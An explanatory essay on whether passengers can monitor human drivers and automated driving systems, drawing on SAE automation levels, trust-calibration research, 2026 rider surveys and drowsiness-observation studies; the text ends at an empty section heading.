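# Trust in human drivers and automated driving systems: can people monitor a driver whose failures do not show?

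## What trusting and monitoring a driver involve

A taxi passenger may notice if the driver yawns, looks away from the road for too long or picks up a phone, and can then speak up or ask the driver to pull over. In a robotaxi, the driver's seat is empty and an automated driving system drives the car. This system consists of hardware and software that carry out the whole driving task within set conditions, with no human needing to watch. It gives none of the signs people use to judge each other. Its sensors or software can be working badly while the cabin looks and sounds the same, and the passenger may learn of the problem only when the car drives badly.

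This difference may cause some of the unease that people report in surveys about riding without a human driver. It is harder to say how much the passenger has lost, because that depends on what job the person in the car has, what they can observe, and whether they could act on it.

By late 2026, driverless rides were an everyday service in a number of cities. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, operated in 15 US cities at the end of October (Infobae, *Alphabet apuesta por los robotaxis de Waymo*, 2026) and was preparing to open in London and Tokyo. It had about 4,000 vehicles in August (SiliconANGLE, *Waymo details the custom chip in its autonomous driving system*, 2026). In California alone, it completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in September, or roughly 357,000 a week, according to the state regulator's data (Hubbard, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles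 Are Piling Up*, 2026). China's largest operator is Baidu's Apollo Go, which by October was testing or serving the public in 30 cities (杨, *百度Q3财报*, 2026). It was carrying passengers with no driver on board in Shenzhen and Dubai, and was still testing in London and Hong Kong.

### The person's job at each level of automation

The usual way to sort these arrangements comes from *J3016_202104 Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), published by the engineering body SAE International. It sets out six levels, from no automation at Level 0 to full automation at Level 5. Levels 2, 3 and 4 matter most here because each gives the person in the car a different job.

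At Level 2 the system steers, brakes and accelerates, and the person in the driver's seat, the supervising driver, must watch it and take over if it errs. *Driving Automation Definitions*, a plain-language guide to the SAE terms, puts the rule this way: "If you're expected to pay attention, you're still driving". The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, in its guide to the *levels of automation*, describes this driver as always ready to take control "with or without warning", so supervising drivers cannot count on the system to warn them of its mistakes.

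At Level 3 the system does the whole driving task. The driver may do something else, such as read, but must take the wheel again when the system issues a takeover request. The system also does much of the work of detecting problems. According to the table of roles reproduced in Simmons Wavelength's *Level of Driving Automation*, it must determine whether it is about to leave the conditions it was designed for and whether it has a failure that affects its driving. In either case it must issue the request in good time. *SAE Clarifies Autonomous Driving Levels* (CleanTechnica, 2021) explains that the handover is not immediate, so an inattentive driver has some time to prepare.

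A Level 4 system never falls back on a human driver. If it cannot continue, it must bring the vehicle to a minimal risk condition, a stable state that is usually a stop. The people inside are passengers, and in a robotaxi they have no driving controls and no duty to watch.

The levels describe the role designers intended for the person, but people do not always perform it. SAE International gives the example of a driver who uses adaptive cruise control, a Level 1 feature, and stops watching the road. That person is still the driver, but is neglecting the role. The level applies to the feature in use at a given moment rather than to the car, so a person can be required to supervise a car on one stretch of road and be allowed to read in the same car on the next.

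Drivers probably don't keep track of this. Carsten and Martens (2018), in *How can humans understand their automated cars?*, called the line between Levels 2 and 3 "both highly technical and highly tenuous". They asked how a Level 3 driver who has not been watching could know what action the situation requires. They also found the levels too coarse for a driver to work out from them what the car can do, such as whether it can change lanes or handle a roundabout. Kim, Novakazi and colleagues (2026) discuss the scheme's evolution and its critics in *A Taxonomic Odyssey*. The scheme is still adequate for identifying who is supposed to be watching.

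### Trust, reliance and calibration

The standard account of trust in machines comes from Lee and See's review *Trust in automation* (2004), which drew on research into trust between people. Lee and See define trust as an attitude of expecting that an agent will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. The agent can be a machine or a person, so the definition applies equally to taxi drivers and robotaxis.

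Reliance is the act of leaving the task to the agent. Trust makes reliance more likely but does not guarantee it. Lee and See mention operators who trust an automatic system but have no time to switch it on, or who find that switching it on takes more effort than it saves. People can also rely on a system without trusting it. A nervous passenger who has boarded a robotaxi relies on it completely, because they do none of the driving. A supervising driver can rely on the system by degrees, glancing at the road a little less often as the uneventful miles add up.

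Lee and See report that the most widely used definition of trust, from Mayer, Davis and Schoorman in 1995, is a willingness to be vulnerable to another party whether or not one can monitor or control that party. Lee and See write that trust "supplants supervision when direct observation becomes impractical", as it is for a passenger in a robotaxi. This explains what trust does for people but leaves open whether the trust is deserved.

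Trust is calibrated when it matches how reliable the driver or system is. Over-trust exceeds the system's capability, and under-trust, which Lee and See call distrust, falls short of it. Their example of over-trust is the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, which drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground after its automated navigation system malfunctioned and the crew did not intervene. Their example of under-trust is paper mills where operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of the potential benefit. In a car, over-trust leads people to use a system where it is not safe, while under-trust leads them to leave it off and lose any safety gain, as the Dutch road-safety institute SWOV notes in *What driver-related obstacles are involved in self-driving cars?*.

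Carsten and Martens observe that a person can have perfectly calibrated trust in a very unreliable system, as long as that trust is low. Lee and See describe a separate problem, poor resolution, in which large differences in capability produce only small differences in trust. If a robotaxi drove much worse in thick fog than on a dry afternoon, the trust of a passenger who felt equally safe in both would have poor resolution, even if it was about right on average.

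Comfort is easier to measure than calibration, and researchers sometimes use it in place of trust. In *Transfer from Highly Automated to Manual Control*, Schwarz, Brown and colleagues asked 20 people riding in a driving simulator with Level 3 automation to rate their comfort 18 times on a scale from 1 to 7. Some were comfortable throughout, and others grew more comfortable over the course of the drives. Such ratings measure an attitude, but judging whether that attitude is calibrated also requires knowing how well the system drives.

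### Early signs, symptoms and silent failures

People who watch a driver can rely on two kinds of cue. An early sign, such as a yawn, a glance at a phone or a fault message on a screen, appears before the driving gets worse. A symptom is the faulty driving itself, such as drifting out of the lane or braking late. Early signs leave more time to respond, but they are ambiguous, since a driver can yawn and still drive well. Symptoms are less ambiguous but leave less time to respond, sometimes none.

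A human driver's body produces early signs of failure whether or not the driver wants to show them, but an automated system produces them only if someone designs it to. The system must detect that something is wrong and then alert the people in the car. If it does both, the failure is called an alerted failure. If the people in the car get no alert, it is a silent failure, either because the system did not detect its error or because it detected the error and displayed nothing. A silent failure can still have symptoms, such as a swerve, but no message comes before them.

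In practice the two are harder to separate than the definitions suggest. Carsten and Martens looked at the displays of several Level 2 cars then on sale. In the Volvo S90 and the Mercedes E-Class, a small steering-wheel symbol turned from green to grey when the steering assistance was on but not working properly. A driver watching the road, as a Level 2 driver should, would notice that change only by chance. If no sound came with it, the driver's first useful cue would be a symptom, the car starting to drift, even though the system had formally announced the failure.

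Carsten and Martens add that users are likely to assume that a system that is on is working well and will warn them if it isn't. A blank display reassures users who assume this, and a silent failure looks to them exactly like normal operation.

Level 3 depends more than Level 2 on the system warning the driver when it fails, because a driver who is reading has few other ways to notice. Schwarz and colleagues made sure that their simulated system always issued its takeover request, and described a missing request as "a particularly concerning failure mode". Their results therefore apply to drivers who have received a warning. Testing whether supervising drivers catch a failure without one requires separate experiments.

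### Four steps, and why one weak step defeats the rest

Suppose a driver, human or automated, is failing in a way that will cause harm unless someone in the car steps in. For that person to prevent the harm, there must be an early sign or a symptom of the failure. They must notice it, understand that it means danger, and be able to do something that works in the time left.

Each step can fail for its own reasons. A system may misjudge a situation without registering a fault, so no sign appears. A sign may also appear where nobody is looking, like the grey steering wheel. Even with a detailed display, a driver may not understand the system well enough. Carsten and Martens discuss a Tesla screen that showed the surrounding vehicles and lane markings the car had detected. To know when to intervene, a driver had to work out what the car had not detected, which the screen could not show. Carsten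 and Martens judged the display better suited to building trust than to keeping drivers ready.

To act in time, a driver has to return to normal driving, which can take much longer than getting a hand to the wheel. Schwarz and colleagues cite a test-track study in which drivers responded to an urgent alert in a little over two seconds on average. In their own simulator, people answered trivia questions on a tablet while the car drove. After taking over, they needed another 15 to 25 seconds to drive normally again. A passenger cannot take over, and can at most ask the vehicle or its operator to stop.

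The chance that the person prevents the harm is the product of four probabilities:

P(prevented) = P(sign) × P(noticed, given a sign) × P(understood, given noticed) × P(acted in time, given understood)

The word "given" means that each probability after the first covers only the cases that got through the earlier steps, so the formula holds even when the steps influence one another. Since no probability can exceed 1, the product cannot exceed its smallest factor. A person who does three steps very well but almost always fails at the fourth will therefore prevent almost nothing.

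The following example compares a passenger beside a drowsy taxi driver with a passenger in a robotaxi whose system is failing. The numbers are invented and only illustrate the arithmetic.

| Step | Taxi | Robotaxi |
|---|---|---|
| A sign exists | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| The passenger notices it | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| The passenger understands it | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| The passenger can act in time | 0.50 | 0.20 |
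| Harm prevented (product) | 0.18 | 0.006 |

Even in the taxi, where each step succeeds at least half the time, the passenger prevents less than 20 percent of harms. In the robotaxi, the passenger prevents 0.6 percent, and noticing every sign would raise that to only 1 percent. A loud, clear fault message would help much more. If it made the first three steps certain, the passenger would prevent 20 percent of harms. The last step sets that limit, and a better message could not raise it unless the message also came earlier or the passenger had an effective way to stop the car.

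The product measures how effective the passenger is as a safeguard, not how often the driver fails. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that human taxi drivers have 1,000 dangerous lapses over some distance and the automated system has 100 equally dangerous failures over the same distance. The taxi passengers prevent 180 harms, leaving 820. The robotaxi passengers prevent fewer than one, leaving about 99, so they are much safer even though they are almost useless as monitors. If the system failed as often as the human drivers, about 994 harms would remain and the taxi would be safer.

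## Why passengers feel less comfortable without a human driver

Most US adults say they would be uncomfortable riding in a driverless car. Pew Research Center surveyed 5,119 US adults from 17 to 23 February 2026 and asked how comfortable they would be, regardless of whether they had ridden in one before. Seventy-one percent said they would be "not too" or "not at all" comfortable, including 43 percent who said "not at all". Another 16 percent said they would be somewhat comfortable, and 7 percent said extremely or very comfortable.

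Other American surveys from 2026 used different questions and reached similar figures. Batur and Pendyala's *America meets the self-driving car* describes a survey of 8,567 adults in February and March, in which 24.7 percent said they would feel somewhat or very comfortable riding alone in an automated vehicle. JD Power's *Confidence in Self-Driving Vehicles Remains Stalled* (2026), based on a survey of 2,898 vehicle owners in April, found that fewer than one in four are comfortable riding in a fully self-driving vehicle. YouGov's *Driverless Cars* (2026), a poll of 1,112 adult citizens on 1–5 May, asked about safety instead. Only 29 percent said they would feel very or somewhat safe as a passenger in a driverless car, compared with 81 percent in a car driven by a person. The same people answered both questions, so the 52-point difference is a fairly direct measure of how much the missing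 driver matters to them.

The pattern extends beyond the United States. Auto Express' *Brits lead the world in hating self-driving cars* reports YouGov results from eight countries on how comfortable people would feel riding in a self-driving car. The table below adds the "very" and "fairly" answers together.

| Country | Comfortable (%) | Uncomfortable (%) | Don't know (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 43 | 44 | 12 |
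| Poland | 39 | 41 | 20 |
| United States | 31 | 63 | 6 |
| Spain | 30 | 61 | 9 |
| Italy | 28 | 61 | 12 |
| France | 26 | 64 | 10 |
| Germany | 26 | 65 | 9 |
| Britain | 20 | 73 | 7 |

People in Singapore and Poland are split almost evenly, and everywhere else clearly more people are uncomfortable than comfortable. Auto Express gives no sample sizes or dates, so small differences between countries mean little. Its article also describes the British 73 percent as uncomfortable with allowing driverless cars on UK roads, but its table is about riding in one, and someone could easily object to only one of those.

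In a survey by the car-industry company Cox Automotive, reported in October 2026, 61 percent of people who had never ridden in a robotaxi said the lack of a human driver made them uncomfortable, according to Scripps News' *More Americans are open to robotaxis, but many still have concerns*. Even so, 55 percent of Americans in the survey were open to using a robotaxi.

Most US and British adults say they would choose a taxi with a human driver over a driverless one even if cost and convenience were equal. When YouGov asked 1,002 US adults on 29 August 2025, 78 percent chose the human driver and 9 percent chose the driverless car. Among 1,000 British adults asked that October, the split was 85 to 6. These answers could reflect beliefs about safety, the wish for company, concern for drivers' jobs or other reasons.

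### Riders, non-riders and unfamiliarity

People who have ridden in a driverless car are much more comfortable with riding in one than people who have not. In Pew's survey, 40 percent of those who had ridden in one said they would be extremely or very comfortable, compared with 5 percent of those who had not. Batur and Pendyala also counted people who were "somewhat comfortable" and found 72 percent compared with 21 percent.

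These people chose to ride, so their comfort doesn't show that riding builds trust. Those who already liked the idea of riding without a human driver were more likely to book a trip, and they would have been more comfortable than average even if they had learned nothing from it.

Pew's figures allow a rough check of whether this self-selection could explain the whole gap. Out of 1,000 adults, about 50 have ridden, and 20 of them are extremely or very comfortable, as are about 48 of the 950 who have not ridden. If riding changed nobody's mind, these 68 people were comfortable all along, and 20 of them (29 percent) have taken a ride, compared with 30 of the other 932 (3 percent). Comfortable people would therefore have to be about nine times as likely to ride as everyone else.

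A difference of that size is plausible. Batur and Pendyala found that 12.8 percent of adults aged 25 to 44 had ridden in an automated vehicle, compared with 1.1 percent of those aged 65 and over. The rate was 18.1 percent among people with graduate degrees and 3.1 percent among those with some college or an associate degree. Since the rate differs more than tenfold between age groups, it could differ ninefold between people with different attitudes to the cars. Riding may still have an effect, but the gap could look the same without one.

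There is some evidence that riding in automated vehicles improves people's opinion of them. Marketplace's *Americans are warming up to the idea of autonomous vehicles, survey finds* reports that 83 percent of riders in the Cox survey said their perception of the vehicles had improved after riding. Comparing riders with their earlier selves is better than comparing them with other people, but it relies on their memory of what they used to think. The result also covers only people who chose to ride. A proper test would offer free rides to a random half of a group that includes reluctant people and compare the comfort of everyone who got the offer with that of everyone who did not.

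It is also uncertain who counts as a rider. The share of Americans who say they have ridden is 4 percent in YouGov's May poll, 5 percent in Pew's survey, 7 percent in Batur and Pendyala's and 18 percent in Cox's. In *More Americans See Driverless Car Future; Few Show Interest*, James reports 10 percent from an October 2025 Gallup poll. The surveys use different samples, and some respondents may be counting a trip in a car with a supervising driver.

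If riding in driverless cars makes passengers more comfortable, then unfamiliarity is part of the reason they were uncomfortable at first. Knowing more about the technology does not seem to be enough to make people comfortable, though riding may still do so. JD Power found that the share of consumers who could correctly identify full automation rose from 43 percent in 2024 to 58 percent in 2026, but its confidence index, which combines comfort with self-driving vehicles and interest in buying one, was 39 out of 100 in both years. In Gallup's polls, the share of Americans who consider fully driverless vehicles the safest option on the road fell from 18 percent in 2018 to 13 percent in 2025. Driverless cars became far more common over those years, so people who heard more about them did not, on the whole, come to think them safest.

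### Signs, company and control

*A User-driven Design Framework for Robotaxis* (Deng and He, 2026) provides the most direct evidence that the lack of visible signs bothers robotaxi passengers. Deng and He interviewed 18 robotaxi users in China, aged 19 to 29, whose experience ranged from one ride to more than 100. One woman, who had taken two rides in Shanghai, complained that she did not know the car's "health condition", such as its tyre pressure or whether the battery was full. On her second ride the dashboard showed "sensor lost", which she did not understand. She said a more nervous person could have found the message quite scary.

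Her account supports the idea that passengers miss having signs to read, but the early sign she did get made her more uneasy because she could not tell whether it meant danger. Deng and He also cite an experiment by Gu and colleagues in which detailed written explanations helped keep passengers' sense of safety stable during incidents. This suggests understanding matters, though explaining an incident is different from revealing a hidden fault.

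Other interviews count against the idea. A man in Wuhan with more than 100 rides said he had worried at first that the car might run out of power or lose its signal. The worry faded as the trips went well, although these faults were no easier to foresee on his hundredth ride than on his first. A woman in Shenzhen said she watched the road more in a robotaxi than with a human driver, because with a human she tended to leave that responsibility to the driver. If many taxi passengers do the same, they are not reading the driver for signs of failure, and they lose little when the driver is gone. Being able to see the driver can also be unpleasant. Two of the women preferred robotaxis partly because they had ridden with men who sped through yellow lights late at night, or whose tiredness turned into shouting. (Deng and He's interviewees had all chosen to ride, so people who refuse to do so for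 any reason are missing.)

The surveys more clearly support the lack of anyone to speak to as a reason for discomfort, if the concern is getting help rather than having a conversation. In YouGov's May poll, 49 percent named "lack of human assistance" as a disadvantage of driverless taxis, while 27 percent named "no social interaction" as a disadvantage and 34 percent named it as an advantage. Business Motoring's *Two-thirds have doubts about driverless taxis on roads* reports a similar pattern from a British survey by the lender Startline, in which 32 percent wanted someone present if something went wrong with the journey, 11 percent said they liked talking to the driver, and 9 percent would rather not deal with one.

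Company alone does not reassure people either. Batur and Pendyala found that 24.7 percent of people were comfortable riding alone and 16.1 percent were comfortable sharing the vehicle with strangers. Unlike a driver, a fellow passenger has no responsibility for the trip. In a virtual-reality study by Brandt and colleagues, described by Deng and He, robotaxi passengers received text alone, text with audio, or both together with a human avatar. Trust rose as the communication became richer. Part of what a driver provides may therefore be replaceable, but the avatar also delivered information, so the result does not separate the effect of being informed from the effect of having someone there.

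Loss of control is the reason people endorse most widely. Three in four Americans in Batur and Pendyala's survey wanted to be able to take manual control of an automated vehicle if something went wrong. The Shanghai passenger described a "sense of helplessness" at being unable to intervene. The interview study's first author felt the same on one of the pair's research rides, when the car drove abnormally slowly and she could see no emergency button.

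Passengers cannot take the wheel in a taxi or a driverless car, so the lack of manual control cannot by itself explain why people feel safer in a taxi. In a driverless car, they also lose the chance to tell a driver to slow down or stop. Two comparisons also suggest that control explains less than its popularity as a reason implies. People who had ridden in a driverless car were as likely to want manual control as people who had not, but were more than three times as likely to feel comfortable. When YouGov asked whether a driverless car or a car "driven by you" was safer to ride in, 72 percent chose their own driving, and 65 percent chose the human when the alternative was a car driven by "an average person". The difference is only 7 percentage points, so most of the preference is for a human driver, whoever it is. These answers concern beliefs about safety, though, and someone could believe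 a taxi is safe and still dislike having no say in how it is driven.

### Safety standards, harm and blame

People may also demand more safety from a machine than from a person. In the Cox survey, 64 percent of those who had never ridden in an automated vehicle wanted one to be "significantly safer" than a human driver, according to Marketplace. "Significantly" does not specify how much safer, and the result does not show whether the same people would accept a driverless car that was exactly as safe as a taxi.

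A stricter standard is not needed to explain the discomfort in any case. In YouGov's May poll only 7 percent thought a driverless car was currently safer to ride in than a car driven by an average person. Asked what widespread use would do to traffic deaths and injuries, 34 percent expected an increase and 21 percent a decrease. Someone who believes that robotaxis crash more often has an ordinary reason to avoid them, whether or not the belief is correct. (The crash records come later.)

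To separate the two explanations, an experiment would have to fix the risk. Researchers could tell people the rate of serious crashes for a ride, call the driver a human for a random half of them and a machine for the rest, and find the highest rate that each group accepts. The stricter standard is then the ratio

k = (highest crash rate accepted from a human) / (highest crash rate accepted from a machine)

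If people accepted one serious crash per million rides from human drivers but only one per four million from machines, k would be 4. If k were 1, people would hold both to the same standard, and their discomfort would have to come from believing that machines are more dangerous or from something other than risk. The Cox and YouGov questions cannot provide a value for k because they do not specify a level of risk.

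People may also react more strongly to harm when a machine causes it. JD Power found that 54 percent of consumers had high trust in self-driving vehicles for picking up food, but only 31 percent did for transporting children. Trust fell as the stakes rose, but without the same question about human drivers, the survey does not show whether this is specific to machines. Parents are also careful about which people drive their children. One of Deng and He's interviewees came closer to objecting to machines themselves. He said it made him uneasy to hand the fate of a living being to something lifeless, and that the more people were travelling with him, the less likely he would be to choose a robotaxi.

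Some of the stronger reaction may be reasonable. When a taxi driver brakes dangerously, a passenger learns mainly about that driver. Robotaxis in a fleet can run the same software, so a mistake by one is evidence about the others. The interviewee who was uneasy about machines made this point when he said that the cars were basically standardized and that rating one really meant rating the code. An experiment on reactions to harm would need to give people identical descriptions of a crash, change only who or what was driving, and ask whether they were judging that one vehicle or all vehicles like it.

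In YouGov's poll, fewer people named "liability confusion after accidents" as a disadvantage (40 percent) than technical malfunctions (59 percent) or difficulty with unexpected situations (53 percent). In the Chinese interviews, some passengers worried that they would be blamed themselves. A 20-year-old thought that he might be held responsible if the car hit someone, because there was no driver and he had ordered the ride. The woman who watched the road more closely said she would rather not be able to set the car's speed, since a crash at a speed she had chosen would be her fault. Giving passengers more settings may therefore not reassure all of them. Clear liability rules could remove the concern about blame without making the ride feel any safer.

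### Jobs

In YouGov's American poll, 59 percent saw the effect on jobs as a disadvantage of driverless vehicles, and the same share cited malfunctions. Auto Express reports that more than 60 percent of Britons expect driverless vehicles to have a negative impact on jobs. KPBS's *UCSD study reveals public remains skeptical about driverless vehicles* describes an analysis of 4,631 US adults by Behram Wali of the University of California San Diego and his colleagues. Around 85 percent expected driverless cars to cause job losses, and more than 62 percent said they would probably or definitely not want to ride in one.

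Wali argues that willingness to ride is directly tied to fears about jobs and inequality, and that awareness campaigns cannot settle those fears. In his data, however, people with more education and income, or who knew more about automated vehicles, were both more willing to ride and more likely to think that the technology would disrupt jobs. So expecting job losses does not by itself stop people from riding. It is a good reason to oppose robotaxis in one's city or to choose a human driver out of solidarity, but it does less to explain why someone would feel unsafe in the back seat.

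### Blind and low-vision passengers

Sighted passengers may feel less comfortable in a robotaxi because they can no longer watch a driver for signs of failure, such as yawning or looking at a phone. Blind passengers offer a useful test of this explanation. They cannot see these signs in a human driver, so if this explanation is right, removing the driver should bother them less.

Ma, Gomez and colleagues (2025), in *Designing for Dignity while Driving*, held six focus groups in one Australian city with 16 blind or low-vision people, seven of them totally blind. Each group discussed driverless cars, then spent about 50 minutes in a people carrier whose human driver did not speak to them, to imitate an automated ride. Afterwards, they discussed how a vehicle should communicate.

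Several comments fit the prediction. One man said that "if we can't see the driver, it might as well be driverless". Another said that blind people place absolute trust in others every day, and that a blindfolded sighted person in a driverless car would not be used to doing so. Ma and colleagues call this initial trust "faith" and think blind passengers have more of it than sighted passengers. Participants also spoke of "blind faith" when they described riding with drivers they did not know.

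Participants still wanted the driver to explain symptoms such as sudden hard braking, on demand and preferably by voice. One woman would want to ask the car what had just happened, and another participant recalled how much it had helped when a companion explained that someone had pulled out in front of them. Several disliked constant updates about things they could do nothing about. Smooth, predictable driving reassured participants, and mechanical failure concerned them less. This fits the explanation that passengers miss having someone to ask at least as well as the explanation that they miss having signs to read.

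The study can show that some people see little difference between an unseen driver and no driver, and why they say so. It cannot show how common this view is among blind people, or that lack of sight causes it, since there was no sighted group for comparison. Participants knew that a human was driving, and all of them could travel to the study in person. Before the discussion, the researchers played a Waymo promotional video in which the head of an organisation for the blind explains why she uses the service, which may have encouraged favourable answers. Blind people also stand to gain more from driverless cars than most. One participant thought having one would raise his chance of finding work by "10,000%", and a person with so much to gain may accept a risk that would trouble someone who already drives.

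Sighted passengers could provide a cleaner test. Researchers could drive two groups along the same route, one with the human driver visible and the other with the driver behind an opaque screen. They would truthfully tell both groups that a person is driving, quote the same crash rate, and let them speak to the driver over an intercom. If the screened group were less comfortable, hiding the driver would be the likely cause. A third group could ride in an automated car with the same crash rate and a person to speak to over the same intercom. Comparing this group with the screened group would show how much discomfort remains for other reasons.

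None of the surveys, interviews or focus groups described here tests whether passengers are uneasy because they cannot see a failure coming. YouGov's list of ten disadvantages includes technical malfunctions but does not separate hidden faults from obvious ones, so the 59 percent who chose that item could fear either or both. The woman who saw "sensor lost" comes closest to naming hidden failure as her worry, but she is one person. The explanation is therefore plausible, but there is direct evidence that passengers want someone who can help if something goes wrong.

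## How well people can see that a human driver is tired or inattentive

Passengers have the most reason to miss a human driver if they can easily see when the driver is tired or inattentive. If they usually overlook this in ordinary taxis, switching to a robotaxi takes away less of their ability to monitor the driver than they may think.

Tiredness is hard to establish even after a crash. *Convergent validity of video-based observer rating of drowsiness* (Uchiyama, Sawai and colleagues, 2023) cites statistics that link drowsiness to 2.4 percent of vehicle crashes in the United States and to 16 percent of crashes that required the police in south-west England. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1341* (2021) gives a figure of 10 to 25 percent for fatigue across the European Union. Different definitions probably explain part of this spread, and according to *Tracking Vigilance While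 Driving*, crash databases often under-report fatigue.

### Which signs show, and from which seat

Uchiyama and colleagues used a list of signs of drowsiness based on Japanese government guidelines. A slightly drowsy driver moves their eyes more slowly, and their eyelids droop. At the next stage they blink slowly and often, yawn, touch their face and shift in the seat. A very drowsy driver may shake their head to stay awake or stare blankly at one point, and in the last stage the eyes close and the head tips forward or back. Sleepy drivers may also swerve, make large steering corrections or run onto the rumble strip.

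An inattentive driver looks down at a phone or screen, or turns their head away from the road. A passenger who happens to look over can recognise a phone in the driver's hand at once, but usually needs longer to judge whether the driver is sleepy.

The table below compares what passengers can see from the front and back seats. The entries are judgements based on where people sit, not measurements.

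| Sign | Front seat | Back seat |
|---|---|---|
| Long blinks, drooping eyelids | From the side, if the passenger turns to look | In the mirror at best |
| Yawning | Visible and often audible | Often audible |
| Stretching, shifting, nodding | Visible | Partly hidden by the seat |
| Eyes off the road | Head turns are clear, eye movements less so | Large head turns only |
| Phone in the hand | Usually visible | Hidden if the driver holds it low |
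| Swerving, late braking | Visible and felt | Felt, and partly visible |

People cannot see most of these signs in the dark, when drivers are likely to be sleepiest. Taxi passengers usually sit in the back, where they have a poorer view of the driver.

Sleepy drivers' blinks last longer, but usually by too little for a passenger to notice. In the video clips used in Ahlstrom, Fors and colleagues (2015), *Video-based observer rated sleepiness versus self-reported subjective sleepiness in real road driving*, alert drivers' blinks lasted 104 milliseconds on average and very sleepy drivers' blinks lasted 126, a difference of about a fiftieth of a second. A passenger would have to catch one of the occasional much longer closures.

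### Rating sleepiness from the back seat

A Swedish road experiment comes close to testing how well a passenger can see that a driver is sleepy. Anund, Fors and colleagues (2013), in *Observer Rated Sleepiness and Real Road Driving*, had 24 people drive on the motorway between Linköping and Jönköping. Each made three drives of about two hours, the last starting at 23:30 or 02:30. Every five minutes, the driver rated aloud how sleepy they had felt on the Karolinska Sleepiness Scale, from 1 (very alert) to 9 (fighting sleep).

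A minute before each of these reports, a researcher in the back seat rated the driver as alert (0), showing first signs of sleepiness (1) or severely sleepy (2). The researcher gave one rating based on the driver's face and body, using a screen that showed the face, and another based on the driving. A second researcher sat in front with duplicate controls, ready to take over.

The observers' ratings followed the broad rise in sleepiness over the day and over each drive. Before lunch they stayed close to 0. On the night drive they began low, almost reached 1 after half an hour and approached 1.5 by the end. Drivers scored their own sleepiness at 4.7 on average when observers rated their face and body as alert, and at 7.5 when observers saw severe sleepiness. However, the same rating corresponded to different self-scores at different hours. At night, drivers who looked alert to the observers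 gave themselves an average of about 6, which means "some signs of sleepiness" on the scale.

Observers did much worse at telling when a driver had become sleepier. Anund and colleagues tested this by grouping the drivers' scores into three levels (1–5, 6–7 and 8–9) and comparing changes in level with changes in the observers' ratings of the face and body.

| Driver's own level | Observer: fall | Observer: no change | Observer: rise | Total |
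|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fell | 31 | 35 | 7 | 73 |
| Did not change | 51 | 631 | 77 | 759 |
| Rose | 5 | 69 | 15 | 89 |
| Total | 87 | 735 | 99 | 921 |

The drivers' sleepiness rose a level 89 times, and the observers recorded a rise in only 15 of those intervals, or 17 percent. Ratings based on the driving instead of the face were no better, matching 12 of the 89 rises.

The table also suggests that a passenger's impression that a driver is getting sleepier is only weak evidence that the driver is. Observers recorded 99 rises in sleepiness, and 15 of them (15 percent) matched a real one. Real rises occurred in 89 of the 921 intervals (10 percent), so 99 random guesses would have matched about 10.

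Anund and colleagues report that the two sets of ratings were consistent in 73 percent of intervals, but nearly all of that agreement comes from the 631 intervals in which neither rating changed. An observer who wrote "no change" every time would have agreed with the driver in 82 percent of intervals without detecting any of the changes the driver reported.

This test is strict, because an observer who noticed the change five minutes late got no credit. On a long drive, a five-minute delay may not matter. Someone who rides for two hours with a driver who is getting tired has many chances to notice, and the rising night ratings suggest that they often would. A taxi passenger on a 15-minute ride has few chances and doesn't know how the driver looks when alert.

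The drivers' own scores are also an imperfect measure of sleepiness. Observers' ratings of the face and body correlated more strongly with the measured length of drivers' blinks (0.36) than the drivers' own scores did (0.24). Some of the 84 rises that seemed to be false alarms may therefore have reflected real sleepiness that the driver did not notice or admit. In one of the experiments that Ahlstrom and colleagues drew on, a driver said she had reported 8 instead of 9 because she was afraid the researchers would end the drive.

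Only six people observed the drivers, and one of them covered all 24 of the first drives. All six were researchers who had a rating guide, a screen and an instruction to watch. They also heard the driver's previous score four minutes before giving their own, though Anund and colleagues found only a weak link between the two (0.21). Ordinary passengers have none of this help and would probably do worse, although a husband or wife who knows how the driver looks when tired might do better. Only 7 of the 24 drivers completed the night drive, so the data lack some of the sleepiest stretches, which might have been the easiest to rate.

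In the earlier taxi example, a sign appeared and the passenger noticed it 48 percent of the time. Replacing that number with the Swedish figure of 17 percent lowers the share of harms the passenger would prevent from 18 percent to about 6 percent. This is not an estimate of what passengers achieve, because a rise in sleepiness is not the same as a dangerous lapse, but the invented numbers may well have overstated how much passengers can prevent.

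### Why raters in a simulator study did better

Uchiyama and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion about human observers. They had people in their twenties follow a car along a monotonous night-time expressway in a simulator, and three experienced raters scored the drivers' drowsiness from video of their faces. The raters' scores correlated with every other measure the team took, including brain activity, eye closure and how much the car wandered in its lane. Their average correlation with the drivers' own sleepiness scores was about 0.76, converted from the transformed values in the paper. The corresponding figure in the Swedish study was 0.44, but the two teams calculated their correlations differently, so the real gap may be smaller.

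The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Both found that ratings rise and fall with drowsiness across a whole day of driving. The poor result from Anund and colleagues concerned changes within a particular five minutes, which Uchiyama and colleagues did not test.

The simulator raters also had an easier job. They scored video in five-second pieces, and the score for each five-minute stretch averaged up to 180 judgements from the three raters, while the Swedish score was one judgement by one person. The simulator raters watched close-up infrared video of each driver's face, while the Swedish observer had to watch a face and the driving from a moving car, sometimes in the dark.

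The drivers differed as well. Uchiyama and colleagues analysed only the 17 of their 24 participants whose sleepiness varied enough, which makes a correlation easier to find. Some became so drowsy that the car wandered by metres. On a real motorway, drivers fight sleep because they could die, and the effort may hide some of the signs. (The simulator team worked for Toyota companies, which have a commercial interest in detecting drowsiness.)

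Ahlstrom and colleagues asked 40 untrained people to rate 54 one-minute clips of drivers on real roads as alert, sleepy or very sleepy. The raters first practised on ten clips with the answers supplied. Their ratings matched the drivers' own reports 41 percent of the time, compared with the 33 percent expected from guessing. They rated almost a quarter of the clips of very sleepy drivers as alert. Their confidence had little relation to whether they were right.

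The footage was poor, especially at night, so Ahlstrom and colleagues ran an easier test with better-quality daytime clips. They showed ten human-factors researchers two clips of each of four bus drivers, one in which the driver was alert and one in which the driver was very sleepy, and asked which was the sleepy one. The researchers were right 35 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing. Four drivers are too few to show that experts are worse than chance in general. Researchers sometimes treat agreement between raters as a sign of accuracy, but in two of the four pairs all ten raters chose the wrong clip. The raters said afterwards that they had trouble telling boredom from sleepiness.

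Ahlstrom and colleagues cite laboratory work in which untrained observers could tell photographs of sleep-deprived people from photographs of the same people after a normal night's sleep. But observers seem to learn much less from a short look at someone who is driving and trying to stay awake.

### Failures with little or no early sign

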